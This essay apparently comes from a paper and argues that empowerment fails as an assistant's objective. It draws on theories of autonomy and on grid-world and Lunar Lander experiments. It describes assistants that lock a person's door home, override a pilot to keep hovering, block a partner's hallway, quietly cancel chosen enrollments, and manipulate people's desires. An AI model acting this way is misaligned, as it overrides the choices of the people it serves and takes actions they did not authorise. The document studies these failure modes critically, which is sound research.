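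Frankfurt replies that a decisive commitment ends the regress. Suppose someone asks the man who wants to concentrate on his work whether he also wants to want to want this. If he has no doubts or conflicts, he can answer that the question doesn't arise. This stops the regress, but the desire's authority now comes from how decisive the person is, and people can be decisive because someone has trained them to be. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, Frankfurt later relied on a distinct attitude of "satisfaction" instead of a higher-order desire.

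Gary Watson's *Free Agency* (1975) explains free action in terms of people's values instead. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with his racket without seeing anything good in doing so. On Watson's view, people act unfreely when such desires keep them from what they most value. He also compares two men who give up sex. One thinks his sexual desires are the work of the devil and sees no loss in ignoring them. The other sees value in sex but judges that a celibate life would fulfill him more. The lawyer who joins the order after years of thought resembles the second man, since she knows what she is giving up and thinks the life she has chosen is worth it. Empowerment measures the options she loses but doesn't take account of her judgment that the loss is worthwhile.

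Watson's account has its own difficulty, because people don't always identify with their best judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on personal autonomy gives the example of a woman who concludes that she has overriding reason to give up her child for adoption, yet cannot identify with the desire to do it. If she keeps the child, she acts against her own judgment, but it would be strange to say that someone else is running her life.

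### Where a desire came from

A skilled manipulator could give someone a new desire together with a wholehearted wish to be moved by it. Frankfurt wrote that if somebody deliberately turns another person into a willing addict, both may be fully responsible for the drug-taking, just as two people who flip separate switches at the same moment are each fully responsible for turning on a light. He may be right about responsibility, but it is harder to believe that the addict is self-governing, because the manipulator chose both the desire and the addict's approval of it.

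Gerald Dworkin, who questioned whether more choice is always better, added a condition to deal with such cases. In *The Concept of Autonomy*, Dworkin (1981) held that people are autonomous when they identify with the influences that motivate them and do so with *procedural independence*, meaning that nothing influences the process of identifying in a way that makes it "in some way alien to the individual". Indoctrination would violate this condition. The condition restricts only how people come to endorse their motives, so someone who freely chooses a life of obedience can satisfy it.

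It is hard to decide which influences are alien. Parents, teachers and friends shape everyone's reflection, and defining the bad influences as those that undermine autonomy is circular. Samantha Vice's thesis *Personal Autonomy: Philosophy and Literature* (1999) argues that people can meet both of Dworkin's conditions and still clearly lack autonomy. One reply is to specify what the bad influences do, such as preventing people from comparing their desires with their other beliefs or from imagining that they might be wrong. Dworkin later dropped the requirement that people identify with their desires and instead required that they be able to ask whether they do. People can, after all, recognize a bad temper as theirs without approving of it.

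In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), John Christman accepts that nobody creates their own will from nothing, and judges a desire by how it developed. The desire is autonomous if the person did not resist its development while paying attention to it, or would not have resisted had they paid attention. The lack of resistance must not be due to anything that inhibits self-reflection, and the reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception. Suppose a surgeon's ambition grew out of her father's habit of showing affection only when she talked about medicine. If she would have resisted the ambition had she noticed this at the time, it is not autonomous, even if she enjoys surgery.

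The test gives an awkward result for people who are glad of something they once resisted, such as a pianist who hated the lessons forced on him as a child. Christman's later condition of "non-alienation", which *Autonomous by default* (Quante, 2012) examines, handles this better because it depends on whether the person would feel estranged from the desire if he reflected on its history now. A harder objection to answer is that a thorough indoctrinator would also teach followers to welcome the indoctrination. Christman can answer that their approval doesn't count if the indoctrination has damaged their ability to reflect. But someone must then judge whether it has, and loyal followers will not agree with outsiders about that.

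*Disputing Autonomy* (2008) calls accounts like Frankfurt's "structural" and accounts like Dworkin's and Christman's "procedural". On a structural account, autonomy depends on how a person's mind is arranged now, so a sufficiently detailed description of the present could be enough to measure it. On Christman's account, two people with identical minds and identical options could still differ in autonomy because of how they came to be that way.

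### How the will drops out of the formula

The mutual information between a person's actions and what follows depends on two things: p(a), the probability that the person takes action a, and p(s | a), the probability that state s follows from it. Written out in full,

I(A; S) = Σ p(a) p(s | a) log₂ [ p(s | a) / p(s) ],

where the sum runs over all actions and states, and p(s) is the overall probability of s. The term p(s | a) describes the person's body and surroundings, including which doors open, how much the person can lift, and how other people will respond. For a fixed body and surroundings, the person's desires, values and resolutions can affect the result only through p(a). But empowerment is the maximum over all possible ways of setting p(a). The calculation therefore discards the probabilities that describe the actual person and puts in whichever ones give the highest figure.

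Suppose two novices live in the same convent. One joined after years of thought, and the other grew up in a sect that punished every question and taught her to want this life. Each can go to seven places in the convent or walk out of the gate, so each has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of empowerment. Frankfurt's account might rate them equally, if the second novice endorses her life without reservation. Dworkin and Christman would distinguish them. No measure computed only from the novices' options could distinguish them, whether it counts the options, sorts them by similarity or weights them by quality, because both novices have the same options.

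We can use Frankfurt's addicts to test the objection that indoctrination and addiction do reduce people's options and the modeler has failed to include this. Each of the three addicts has two possible outcomes if the modeler counts refraining as something an addict could physically do, and one if the modeler decides that the craving makes refraining impossible. Goal-attainment power depends on what would happen if each man tried to abstain, and all three would fail because the addiction is equally irresistible in each. The table assumes that the only goals are taking the drug and abstaining, and it ignores delay.

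| | Unwilling addict | Wanton addict | Willing addict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does he want the craving to win? | No | He has no view | Yes |
| Empowerment, if refraining counts as possible | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Empowerment, if it does not | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Goal-attainment power | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The modeler's decision changes the figures but never distinguishes the three men. Option value, calculated with Kreps's formula, could distinguish them because it depends on what people want. However, the formula doesn't specify whether the unwilling addict's "taste" is his craving or his wish to be rid of it. Whoever applies the formula must first decide which it is, and Frankfurt's theory was meant to answer that question.

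A more promising reply is to treat the person's mind as part of the world. Suppose each novice may read one of four books, and the model's states record only her outlook on life. If each book would leave the thoughtful novice with a different outlook and none would change the other novice's, the first has 2 bits of empowerment and the second has 0. Empowerment can then distinguish an open mind from a closed one, and many accounts of autonomy require the capacity to revise one's views. But a third novice, so suggestible that every book converts her completely, would also have 2 bits, more than a person with firm convictions and good reasons for them.

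### The locked room and the hidden controller

If options and self-government are different, it should be possible to have each without the other. Locke described a man whom others carry, asleep, into a room with someone he longs to see, and then lock in. The man wakes, is delighted with the company and stays. Locke thought nobody would doubt that he stays voluntarily, yet the man is not at liberty, because he could not leave if he preferred to. He has 0 bits of empowerment over whether he stays or leaves. Unlocking the door would give him 1 bit without changing what he does or why.

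The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Locke On Freedom* point out that the man doesn't know about the lock, and this helps make the example convincing. Frankfurt observed that people who know they have lost an option may come to want different things. If they lose it without noticing, they can form their desires and make their decisions exactly as before. The example also concerns a single decision. The man can still talk, sit down or look out of the window, so his total empowerment is well above zero.

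Frankfurt had gone further in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969). He attacked the principle that people are morally responsible for an act only if they could have done otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) connects this principle with everyday excuses such as "I had no choice." In Frankfurt's first example, a man called Jones decides to do something, and then someone threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. In one version, Jones panics, forgets his decision and acts out of fear. In another, the threat would have been enough to move him, but he acts for his original reasons. Jones faces the same threat and does the same thing in both versions, but Frankfurt thought he was responsible only in the second.

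One might object that Jones could still have defied the threat, so Frankfurt added a hidden controller named Black. Black wants Jones to perform a certain act but would rather not show himself. He watches for a sign of what Jones is about to decide, such as a twitch that always comes before one of the two decisions. If Jones is about to decide against the act, Black will make him choose it, perhaps by hypnosis or by interfering with his brain. Jones decides on his own to do what Black wants, so Black does nothing. Jones could not have done otherwise, but that fact played no part in what he did, and Frankfurt concluded that he is as responsible as if Black had not been there.

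If the model's states record only which act Jones performs, he has 0 bits of empowerment, whether he acts for his own reasons or under Black's hypnosis. Some philosophers reply that Jones keeps a small alternative, because he could have failed to produce the sign that Black was waiting for, or produced a different one. *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* calls this the "flicker of freedom" response. A modeler could include this alternative by treating the sign as something Jones controls and recording whether Black steps in, which would raise Jones's empowerment to 1 bit. But it would be 1 bit whether he acted for his own reasons or under hypnosis, because empowerment measures what Jones could bring about, not what actually moved him.

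Philosophers still dispute Frankfurt's conclusion. *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* argues that anyone who starts from the commonsense view that responsibility requires alternatives should not change their mind because of Frankfurt's stories. Being responsible for one act is also different from governing a life. The case against empowerment can survive both points because it rests only on the weaker claim that it matters to self-government whether Jones acts for his own reasons or Black makes him act. Even someone who thinks Black's presence excuses Jones can accept that claim.

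### Plenty of options, no say

The opposite case is a person with many options and little self-government. Imagine a man who has inherited a fortune and several houses and can travel wherever he likes. Over the years, a spiritual adviser has convinced him that his own judgment is worthless. He asks the adviser where to live, whom to marry and what to think of his friends, and always obeys. His empowerment is still very high by any ordinary model.

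A defender of empowerment could reply that the model should include the adviser. This works if the adviser controls the bank accounts and would block any purchase he disliked, because then the man has fewer options than it seems. It doesn't work if the adviser relies entirely on the man's wish to obey. The man could still buy a ticket and leave tomorrow, and the formula counts that option, however unlikely he is to use it, because it takes the maximum over all the ways he could act. Black, by contrast, reduces Jones's empowerment by standing ready to intervene, even though he never influences anything Jones does. Empowerment therefore reflects control that removes options, even if nobody ever exercises it, but misses control that works through what people want.

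*Relational* accounts of autonomy offer an explanation of what the adviser has done. According to the encyclopedia's entry on personal autonomy, some of them hold that people need self-respect and self-trust to form their own point of view, and that other people can prevent them from developing either. In *Reconsidering Relational Autonomy*, Baumann (2008) distinguishes two kinds of relational account. On a *causal* account, relationships help or hinder the abilities that make up autonomy. On a *constitutive* account, a person's social position is itself part of being autonomous, so nobody who lives under another's authority can be fully autonomous, however they came to live that way.

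The constitutive version is controversial because it applies to people who chose obedience with a clear mind. *Substantive or Procedural Autonomy* (Walsh, 2023) discusses the standard examples, the willing slave and the deferential housewife. The main objection, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on autonomy in moral and political philosophy, is that such accounts risk reserving autonomy for ways of life the theorist finds acceptable. One reply is that a theory can build in a few values, provided reasonable people with different outlooks could accept them.

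When the lawyer joins the order, she loses both social independence and bits, so the constitutive account and empowerment give the same result. But if she had moved alone to a remote island instead, she might have as few reachable states as in the convent, and nobody would have authority over her. A constitutive account would treat the island and the convent very differently, whereas empowerment could give them the same score.

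### Changing one's mind later

Locke's and Frankfurt's cases are most convincing for a single act. The lock hardly matters if the man in the locked room stays for an evening, but over several years he will probably come to want to leave, and from then on the lock prevents him from living as he wants. People learn things, fall out of love and discover they were wrong, and many accounts of autonomy require that they be able to change their minds in response. A person who can revise their desires but never act on the revision governs little of their own life. Frankfurt himself thought that a free will alone was not complete freedom, which also includes being able to do what one wants.

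This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that options don't matter to autonomy, and it fits Raz's view that an adequate range of options is one of autonomy's conditions. But it gives far more reason to value some options than others. Suppose the man can do eight different things in the locked room, which gives him 3 bits. Unlocking the door would add a ninth possibility and raise his score to log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits. Adding a pack of cards would raise it by the same amount, but if he changes his mind about staying, he will need the door. Walsh suggests accounting for time differently, by treating autonomy as something that comes in degrees and that people exercise over a lifetime. Deferring to others for a while can then be compatible with autonomy, so having fewer options for a year need not be a loss.

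Another reply is that empowerment is not autonomy but can indicate it, much as body temperature is not health but is easy to measure and often shows that something is wrong. Many common threats to self-government, such as imprisonment and poverty, reduce people's options. The Stanford Encyclopedia distinguishes *basic* autonomy, which most adults have, from an ideal that few people reach. An assistant could reasonably assume that its user has basic autonomy and concentrate on what it can improve. Christman (2025), in *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, mentions the idea that technology can be part of the "scaffolding" that supports people's capacity to live autonomously. That idea would leave room for assistants that help people reflect as well as act.

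Philosophers have no agreed definition of self-government to replace empowerment, as a defender of the measure could point out. That is a reason not to give an assistant any of these theories as a formula. But philosophers do agree that brainwashing and addiction are the standard threats to autonomy, and an indicator that can miss both is a poor guide wherever they are likely.

How likely they are depends partly on what the assistant can do. The robots in the grid worlds could move blocks or open doors but couldn't alter what anyone wanted, so leaving the will out of the formula was fairly harmless. It even had an advantage, because changing someone's desires doesn't raise their empowerment in their present situation, so an assistant concerned only with the present gains nothing by trying. But as a reader pointed out to Cannell, changing what people want can raise their later empowerment.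 An assistant that holds conversations and looks years ahead would therefore have a reason to talk the lawyer out of joining the order, and its objective would score an honest argument and a manipulative one equally if both succeeded.

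## Whether the objective keeps people in high-option situations they want to leave

An assistant whose only objective is people's empowerment has a reason to keep them in a situation with many options when they want to leave it for one with few, as they do when they go to bed, retire or land a plane. It could stop them from leaving even if it had no influence over what they want.

### The door home

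Suppose a person is in a building with eight rooms. Every room has eight doors, seven leading to the other rooms and one leading home. Once home, the person stays there and can do nothing further. The assistant can lock doors. Its reward at each step is the person's one-step empowerment, with a discount factor of 0.9, so each step counts for 10% less than the one before. The person wants to leave the rooms and is about to go home.

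If the door home is open, the person has eight possible outcomes, and the assistant scores log₂ 8 = 3 bits. The person then goes home, where their empowerment is 0, and the assistant never scores again. If the assistant instead locks the door home in every room, pushing the door leaves the person in place, which counts as an eighth outcome alongside the seven other rooms. The score stays at 3 bits a step, and the discounted total is 3 + 2.7 + 2.43 + … = 30 bits, ten times the total with the door open.

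This doesn't depend on a failed push counting as an outcome. If the person could also choose to wait in the room, the open door would give nine outcomes, or 3.17 bits, but only once, while the locked door would give eight, or 3 bits, at every step.

Locking every door would reduce the person's empowerment to 0, because every push would then have the same result. Locking even one door besides the exit would also reduce it, because the person would have seven outcomes instead of eight, which gives 2.81 bits a step and 28.1 bits in total. The assistant's best plan is therefore to lock only the exit and let the person wander freely otherwise, so the person could live with it for years without noticing anything wrong until they tried to leave.

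These figures assume the calculation includes the assistant's interference. Suppose the assistant leaves all the doors unlocked but holds shut whichever one the person pushes. If the calculation includes this behavior, the person has 0 bits. If it assumes the assistant does nothing, the person appears to have eight working doors, and the assistant scores its 30 bits even though the person never leaves the first room. Including the interference rules out total confinement, but the assistant still keeps the door home shut.

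Franzmeyer and colleagues' helper tries to increase the number or variety of states that a partner can reach. In their grid experiments, they assume the helper will stay where it is for as many steps as the measure looks ahead. Their calculation therefore accounts for a helper already blocking a doorway, but not for one that would step into it as the partner approached.

### A copilot that would not land

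The clearest evidence from a working system comes from the Lunar Lander study, in which a copilot with a small empowerment bonus helped people land more often. Du and colleagues gave the copilot the reward

landing reward + c × empowerment,

where c is the weight on the bonus. With simulated pilots, they tried weights from 0.00001 to 10 and got the best results at 0.001. Raising the weight generally made the copilot concentrate more on keeping the lander steady. When the weight was too high, the copilot tended to override the pilot and hover in the air. Du and colleagues list this among the limits of their method and accept that an assistant devoted mainly to empowerment may prevent landing altogether.

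Landing in this game corresponds to going home in the building example. A lander in midair can drift in many directions, while one on the ground can't move, so the copilot earns a bonus for each moment in the air and stops earning it when the lander touches down. Because the bonus didn't separate the player's influence from the copilot's, the copilot could also keep collecting it while ignoring everything the player did.

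The bonus used the variance substitute, not true empowerment, and Du and colleagues report the hovering but not how often it happened. But a lander on the ground would score poorly on either measure, so the substitution probably doesn't explain the hovering.

### A helper that blocked the hallway

Franzmeyer and colleagues found a similar failure in a small grid. They first trained a partner to walk to an apple at the end of a dead-end hallway, which it could do without help because the way was clear. They then added a helper and rewarded it for how much choice the partner had, now and later, without telling it about the apple. Two settings controlled how far ahead the helper looked. These were the number of steps over which it counted the partner's reachable states (1, 3 or 12) and the discount factor on its later rewards (0.1 or 0.7).

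With a short look-ahead and the higher discount factor, the helper stayed at the mouth of the hallway. Cells in the hallway offered few moves, so the helper scored better by keeping the partner out, and the partner never got its apple. With a long look-ahead and the same discount factor, the helper moved to a distant cell and left the hallway clear. Franzmeyer and colleagues ran each setting ten times and got the same outcome every time.

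They also tested Du and colleagues' method on this task and on another, in which the helper had to stand on a switch to hold a door open for the partner. The table shows how that method performed at each look-ahead from 1 to 12 steps.

| Steps ahead | Opens the door | Leaves the hallway clear |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 to 5 | Yes | No |
| 6 to 12 | No | No |

Only a look-ahead of two steps passed both tests, and the original setting of ten steps failed both. A developer who didn't already know about the apple couldn't have told that two was the right number. Franzmeyer and colleagues suspect the method did badly because its estimate mixes the helper's own empowerment with the partner's.

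The same helper did well where its partner benefited from having more options. In one task, it handed out three kinds of resources to two consumers, each of whom used only two kinds. The consumers failed to get what they wanted 33.6% of the time when the helper distributed resources at random, 8.1% when it trained on their actual rewards, and 7.9% when it trained on a one-step measure of their choice. In a game of tag, helpers trained in a similar way learned to shield their partner from pursuers. Maximizing options tends to work when, as in these tasks, the partner wants to be somewhere with plenty of options, but an assistant that ignores goals can't distinguish these cases from ones like the hallway, where the partner wants to be somewhere with fewer.

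### Would a longer horizon open the door?

Jacob Cannell, who argued that empowerment is almost all an AI needs to give people, said the lander hovers because the game is short. In reply to a comment on his essay, he wrote that only "myopic" empowerment favors staying in the air. In real life the lander would run out of fuel, a crash would kill the pilot, and a pilot who landed safely could spend years on the mission, so an assistant that looked far enough ahead would land.

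A longer look-ahead helps when the low-option place leads somewhere else. This probably explains why the helper stopped blocking the hallway when it looked 12 steps ahead. In a grid that small, 12 steps amount to an unlimited horizon, so a partner at the end of the hallway could still reach the rest of the grid. Blocking the entrance would have preserved few options and made the hallway's cells unreachable.

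In the eight-room building, nothing leads out of home, and a longer horizon doesn't make the assistant open the door. If the assistant looks two or more steps ahead, the person can reach nine places with the door open and eight with it locked, so it is again choosing between 3.17 bits once and 3 bits at every step. An assistant that discounts the future less has an even stronger reason to lock the door, since a discount factor of 0.99 raises the locked total from 30 bits to 300. The assistant would leave the door open only if its discount factor were below about 0.05, which would give almost no weight to future steps.

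Suppose, to make the example fairer to Cannell, that home is a place to sleep. The person can come back after eight hours, and anyone who stays awake for more than 16 hours permanently collapses. A patient assistant would now open the door, but it would wait until just before the person would collapse, even if they asked to leave earlier, because each extra hour awake adds 3 bits and sleep takes eight hours whenever it begins. The assistant would protect the person's ability to act tomorrow without letting them choose when to go to bed.

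Stephen Zhao, a commenter who had nearly chosen human empowerment as a research project, argued that no fixed horizon works. The assistant is short-sighted if the horizon is too short, and if it is too long, the assistant never lets people spend their money, because savings keep more options open. A fixed cutoff in between would cause strange behavior around that point, and Zhao doubted that a variable one would be easy to build. He gave the example of tourists who take a submarine deep into the ocean, where they can do very little until it surfaces.

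Cannell answered that most such cases exchange one kind of empowerment for another. The submarine tourists give up money and gain knowledge and a good story. He accepted, as he had in his essay, that short-term pleasures such as an expensive meal alone at home are an exception. His reply about the tourists is plausible but very flexible, because nearly anything a person enjoys can count as a gain in some kind of empowerment. An assistant needs numbers to decide whether the trip is worthwhile, and if the knowledge and the story add fewer bits of empowerment than the money provided, it would still keep the tourists ashore.

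Another commenter imagined a person who, after 500 years of climbing mountains and proving theorems, wanted to give up their empowerment entirely. Cannell agreed that this would conflict with the goal of an AI devoted solely to that person's empowerment. He counted this in the objective's favor, because most suicidal people would choose an end to their suffering over death if they believed they could have it. Many people would agree with him about suicide, but his defense depends on why the person wants to leave. The objective doesn't take that reason into account, so an AI pursuing it would also stop someone who was only tired from leaving.

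Cannell and Zhao also disagreed about what the hovering shows. Cannell saw it as an ordinary settings problem, since the copilot worked as intended with the right weight. Zhao replied that empowerment had been appealing because an AI could supposedly maximize it safely, and that a quantity isn't safe to maximize if pursuing it too strongly causes harm. Cannell is right about the game. But for an assistant whose only objective is empowerment, the same point supports Zhao's argument, because there is no weight to adjust.

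### Would a small weight open it?

The assistant may leave the door open if empowerment has only a small weight beside another reward. Suppose the assistant earns 1 point when the person gets home, plus c points for each bit of empowerment. It earns 1 + 3c with the door open and 30c with the door locked, so it leaves the door open if c is less than 1/27, or about 0.037.

The largest safe weight is smaller when the assistant discounts the future less. The limit falls to 0.0034 with a discount factor of 0.99 and to 0.00033 with 0.999, so a weight of 0.001 would open the door at 0.99 but lock it at 0.999. Du and colleagues found their weight by testing values across a millionfold range and counting successful landings. This method is practical in a game with a known aim, but much less so for decisions that people make once.

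This approach also needs a reward for going home, so somebody must have known that the person might want to go there. The lunar copilot had a reward for landing because its designers knew that was the aim. Without a reward for going home, the assistant keeps the door locked however small the positive weight on empowerment, since multiplying both totals by the same number doesn't change which is larger. A small weight is a sensible way to make an assistant that has a goal more cautious, but it doesn't make it possible to help people without knowing their goals.

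### Would counting only what the person does open it?

Someone who is certain to push on the door that leads home has no effective empowerment. The assistant scores 0 whether the door is open and the person leaves, or the door is locked and the person keeps pushing. As with the toggle board, the assistant gains nothing by locking the door on a person who will never give up.

But most people do give up. Suppose the person pushes the locked door once and then wanders evenly among the other seven rooms. From the next step on, their effective empowerment is log₂ 7 = 2.81 bits, and the discounted total is about 25 bits. The objective again favors locking the door, because the person has given up on leaving.

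An assistant could learn this from experience. The training method in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* keeps updating its estimate of the person's influence from new records of behavior, so the data come to include what people do after finding a door locked. The paper's guarantee about rewards doesn't rule this out, because it doesn't cover places that people can't return from.

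The danger is smaller when the assistant cannot stop a person from leaving. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* aims to build assistants that step aside when a person has an important decision to make. Its coding assistant raised a simulated programmer's success rate on challenging problems by an average of 192% compared with an assistant trained to imitate examples. A real programmer who wanted to stop work could close the editor. This safeguard depends on the assistant's limited powers and might not hold if the assistant also managed the programmer's calendar and messages.

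### A rule against taking options away

An assistant could follow a rule against reducing a person's options, rather than maximizing them, and get its aims from elsewhere, such as the person's instructions. Franzmeyer and colleagues briefly suggest something similar but don't test it. They propose treating the blocked hallway as a constrained optimization problem, in which an agent optimizes one quantity while keeping another within limits.

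The limit's effect depends on its wording. One version would require the person always to have at least, say, 2 bits of empowerment. Home offers 0 bits, so an assistant enforcing this minimum would lock the door to keep the person from leaving. A better version would only forbid the assistant from taking actions that reduce the person's empowerment below what it would be if the assistant did nothing.

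Under this second version, whether the assistant may lock the door depends on the length of the horizon. With a one-step look-ahead, the person has eight outcomes whether or not the door is locked, so the rule permits locking it. With a look-ahead of two steps or more, locking the door reduces the reachable places from nine to eight, so the rule forbids it. The assistant then leaves the door open without needing to know that the person wants to go home, which none of the other proposals achieves in this example.

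The rule still has gaps. If it protects only the total number of destinations the person can reach, the assistant could lock the door home and open a new room to compensate, because every destination counts equally. Preventing this requires protecting each destination separately. Relative reachability, the side-effect measure described earlier, does something like this, but it would have to track what the person can reach instead of what the AI can. The rule also depends on its baseline. If "doing nothing" means doing nothing at the present step, the assistant can leave a door locked even if it locked that door itself an hour ago.

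*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* already uses empowerment in roughly this way, treating a drop in a bystander's score as a sign of lost agency. Empowerment seems better suited to this use than to serving as an objective. A fall in the score is a reason to look more closely if the assistant caused it, but it usually isn't the assistant's concern if the person caused it by leaving. A rule of this kind isn't enough to guide an assistant, though, because an assistant that followed only the rule could satisfy it by doing nothing.

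### People who pay for options they do not use

A defender of empowerment might say that the person going home is unusual, because people generally go to some trouble to keep their options open. There is good evidence that they do. In *Keeping Doors Open* (Shin and Ariely, 2004), 157 people played a computer game with three doors, each leading to a room. Players had 100 clicks. Each click inside a room paid 3 cents on average, whichever room it was, and moving to another room used up a click. For some players the doors were permanent, while for others any door ignored for 15 clicks vanished for the rest of the game.

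Players could have earned the most by picking a room and staying there. Those with permanent doors switched rooms 7.5 times on average, while those with vanishing doors switched 16.7 times. Moving to the next room every seven clicks, or about 14 times, would have been enough to keep all three doors open to the end. By switching, players lost 14% of their possible earnings when the doors could vanish and 8% when they couldn't.

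Some of this was sensible exploration, since players didn't know what the rooms paid. In a second experiment, Shin and Ariely therefore told some players that all the rooms had the same average payoff. These players switched less overall, but the threat of vanishing doors affected them about as much as it affected the other players. In a third experiment, they charged some players an extra 3 cents per switch. Across players with and without the charge, vanishing doors still raised the average number of switches from 5.4 to 13.3.

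A fourth experiment let some players bring back a vanished door for free. These players lost no flexibility when a door disappeared, yet they switched doors 10.4 times on average, compared with 6.1 for players with permanent doors and 12.8 for players whose doors vanished for good. Shin and Ariely concluded that people switched more to avoid the unpleasantness of losing an option than to protect their future choices. The experiment divided 91 people among five groups, so this conclusion is less secure than the basic effect.

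Other researchers have replicated the basic effect several times. Ejova, Navarro and Perfors (2009), in *When to Walk Away*, gave 32 people nine doors instead of three. When all the doors paid equally well and could vanish, players typically still had four to six at the end. When some doors paid much better than others, they kept only one to three. People seem to give up options more easily when they can see which ones are worth having.

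Navarro, Tran and Baz (2018), in *Aversion to Option Loss in a Restless Bandit Task*, ran two larger experiments online, with 700 participants and six options. They compared people with a computer model of learning that had closely matched human choices when options were permanent. When options could vanish, people typically had three or four left at the end, while the model had one or two. People also chose less well when options could vanish. In the games where payoffs stayed the same, they ended up picking one of the two best options 82% of the time, compared with at least 93% for people with permanent options.

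It is less clear whether this behavior is a mistake. Neth, Engelmann and Mayrhofer (2014), in *Foraging for Alternatives*, found the same effect in a casino game, where the threat of losing a room raised the average number of switches from 5.5 to 8.9. The effect was larger when the researchers told players that slot machines paid less with use, which is when a player would most need alternatives. It shrank but did not disappear when players believed that the machines improved with use. Neth and colleagues argue that keeping a few options is a reasonable habit when good things can get worse. Navarro and colleagues suggest that people may keep options as a hedge because they know they can't plan very far ahead.

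The experiments support giving options some weight when nobody knows what a person will want, but not maximizing them. Players paid to keep doors open even when they had little use for them, and an assistant that learned from this behavior how much people value options could easily set the value too high. If it then maximized their empowerment, it would push them to keep even more options, when they already tend to keep too many. In Shin and Ariely's game, such an assistant would keep a player switching among three equally good rooms until the clicks ran out.

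The findings also give an assistant reason to treat a person's decision to leave as better evidence of what they want than the number of options they would give up. If people are generally slow to give up options, someone who decides to leave has probably overcome some reluctance. They may still be making a mistake, and an assistant that knows something they don't should tell them.

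## Whether the objective honors choices already made

Leaving is often part of a larger decision, such as taking up a career, marrying or joining a religious order. People who make such a decision usually expect others to treat it as settled, but empowerment gives an assistant no reason to do so. A person's empowerment depends on their present state and on what each action could lead to from there. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, effective empowerment also depends on how the person and the assistant tend to behave. Neither definition includes how the person reached their present state.

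### Eight careers and one enrollment

Suppose a school leaver can enroll in any of eight training programs, each for a different career, and the model's states record only which program she is in. She has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of empowerment. After a year of visiting workplaces, she enrolls in nursing at a college that doesn't let students switch, and her empowerment falls to log₂ 1 = 0 bits. Her classmate, who wanted to be a carpenter, also has 0 bits after an official assigns him to the same program.

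An assistant with access to the college's records could quietly cancel either enrollment and raise that student's empowerment by 3 bits. The classmate would be grateful and the nursing student would lose the result of a year's thought, but the assistant's reward would be the same. Measuring power over goals instead of states doesn't change this. Goal-attainment power depends on how reliably a person could attain each goal. If the eight careers are the goals and we ignore delay, it also falls from 3 bits to 0 when the nursing student enrolls, and returns to 3 if the assistant cancels her enrollment.

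A defender could object that this model leaves out the options that training creates. Suppose each program takes two years, during which students have no choices that the model records, and then qualifies them for 16 jobs that they can move between every year. Suppose also that the assistant adds up one-year empowerment with a discount factor of 0.9. If it leaves a student enrolled, it scores nothing for two years and 4 bits a year after that, for a total of 32.4 bits. If it cancels every enrollment as soon as the college records it, the student stays undecided and the assistant scores 3 bits a year, for a total of 30, so it leaves her enrolled. But if she chose nursing and that qualifies her for only eight jobs, the total for leaving her enrolled falls to 24.3 bits and the assistant cancels. Its decision depends on how many options the program leads to, regardless of who chose it.

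A better defense of the objective is that the assistant could persuade the college to let students withdraw and enroll elsewhere. The nursing student could then still reach all eight careers, so over a horizon of two or more steps she would have 3 bits of empowerment without leaving her program, and canceling her enrollment would not increase her empowerment. Because empowerment counts options that a person will never use, an assistant can often satisfy the objective by keeping a way out open, which most people would welcome.

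This defense doesn't work for effective empowerment. If the student is certain to stay, her effective empowerment is 0 whether or not she could withdraw, so the assistant gains nothing by giving her the option. But it would gain by canceling her enrollment if the shock made her hesitate between programs. The defense also fails for decisions that people want to be final, such as vows, because an assistant that preserves a way out defeats part of the decision.

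### Would it help to record the choice?

A modeler could add the past to the state, so that "in nursing by choice" and "in nursing by assignment" become different states. This doesn't change the scores, because adding the same fact to every outcome a student can reach only relabels the outcomes, and relabeling doesn't change a channel's capacity. The student who chose nursing and her classmate who was assigned to it can still reach only one state each, so both have 0 bits. If the assistant cancels the first student's enrollment, she can reach eight states, which still gives 3 bits even though all eight now include the fact that she once chose nursing.

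Recording everything that happens from now on makes the problem worse, because different sequences of events that end in the same state then count as different outcomes. If the assistant cancels the student's enrollment every year and she chooses again from eight options each time, three years of choices can produce 8³ = 512 different histories, or 9 bits.

A record can affect the score if it changes what can happen next. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* uses the assistant's own promises this way in an appendix, where the model removes any action the assistant has promised not to take. A modeler could treat the person's decisions similarly and forbid the assistant to cancel any enrollment marked "by choice". The rule, not the objective, would then protect the nursing student. An assistant maximizing empowerment would have no reason to adopt the rule and some reason to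 look for exceptions to it.

### Why a decision should count

The philosopher Michael Bratman offers one reason a past choice matters, even if a student who still wants to be a nurse can simply enroll again. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), he argued that intentions are different from desires. A person can want to be both a nurse and a carpenter, but intending to be a nurse settles the question. Someone with that intention resists reconsidering it, rules out conflicting options, and makes further decisions about how to carry it out. The student rents a room near the college and turns down a job in another city. Because people have limited time to think, they can manage complicated projects only if they don't reconsider every decision each day.

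Bratman later extended this into an account of self-government. Frankfurt's critics had asked why a higher-order desire should represent the person any more than the desire it is about. Bratman answered that some plans are policies about which desires to give weight to when deliberating, and that these policies have authority because they organize a person's life over time. On this view, narrowing eight possible careers to one is an ordinary part of governing oneself. Someone who kept all eight open forever would have the highest empowerment in bits but very little of a plan to govern their life by.

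Bratman thought people could sometimes reasonably reconsider their plans. In one of his examples, a pianist has dinner with a friend every evening before performing. He intends to drink only one glass of wine, because a second would spoil his playing, but when his friend offers the second he would rather have it. Bratman held that it can be rational for him to follow his earlier intention if he would later be glad he had and would regret giving in. If he learned that evening's performance was off, he could sensibly reconsider. Planning therefore still works when people sometimes change their own minds, but not when an assistant reopens their plans without asking. Empowerment gives the assistant the same 3 bits for canceling an enrollment whether or not the student asked it to.

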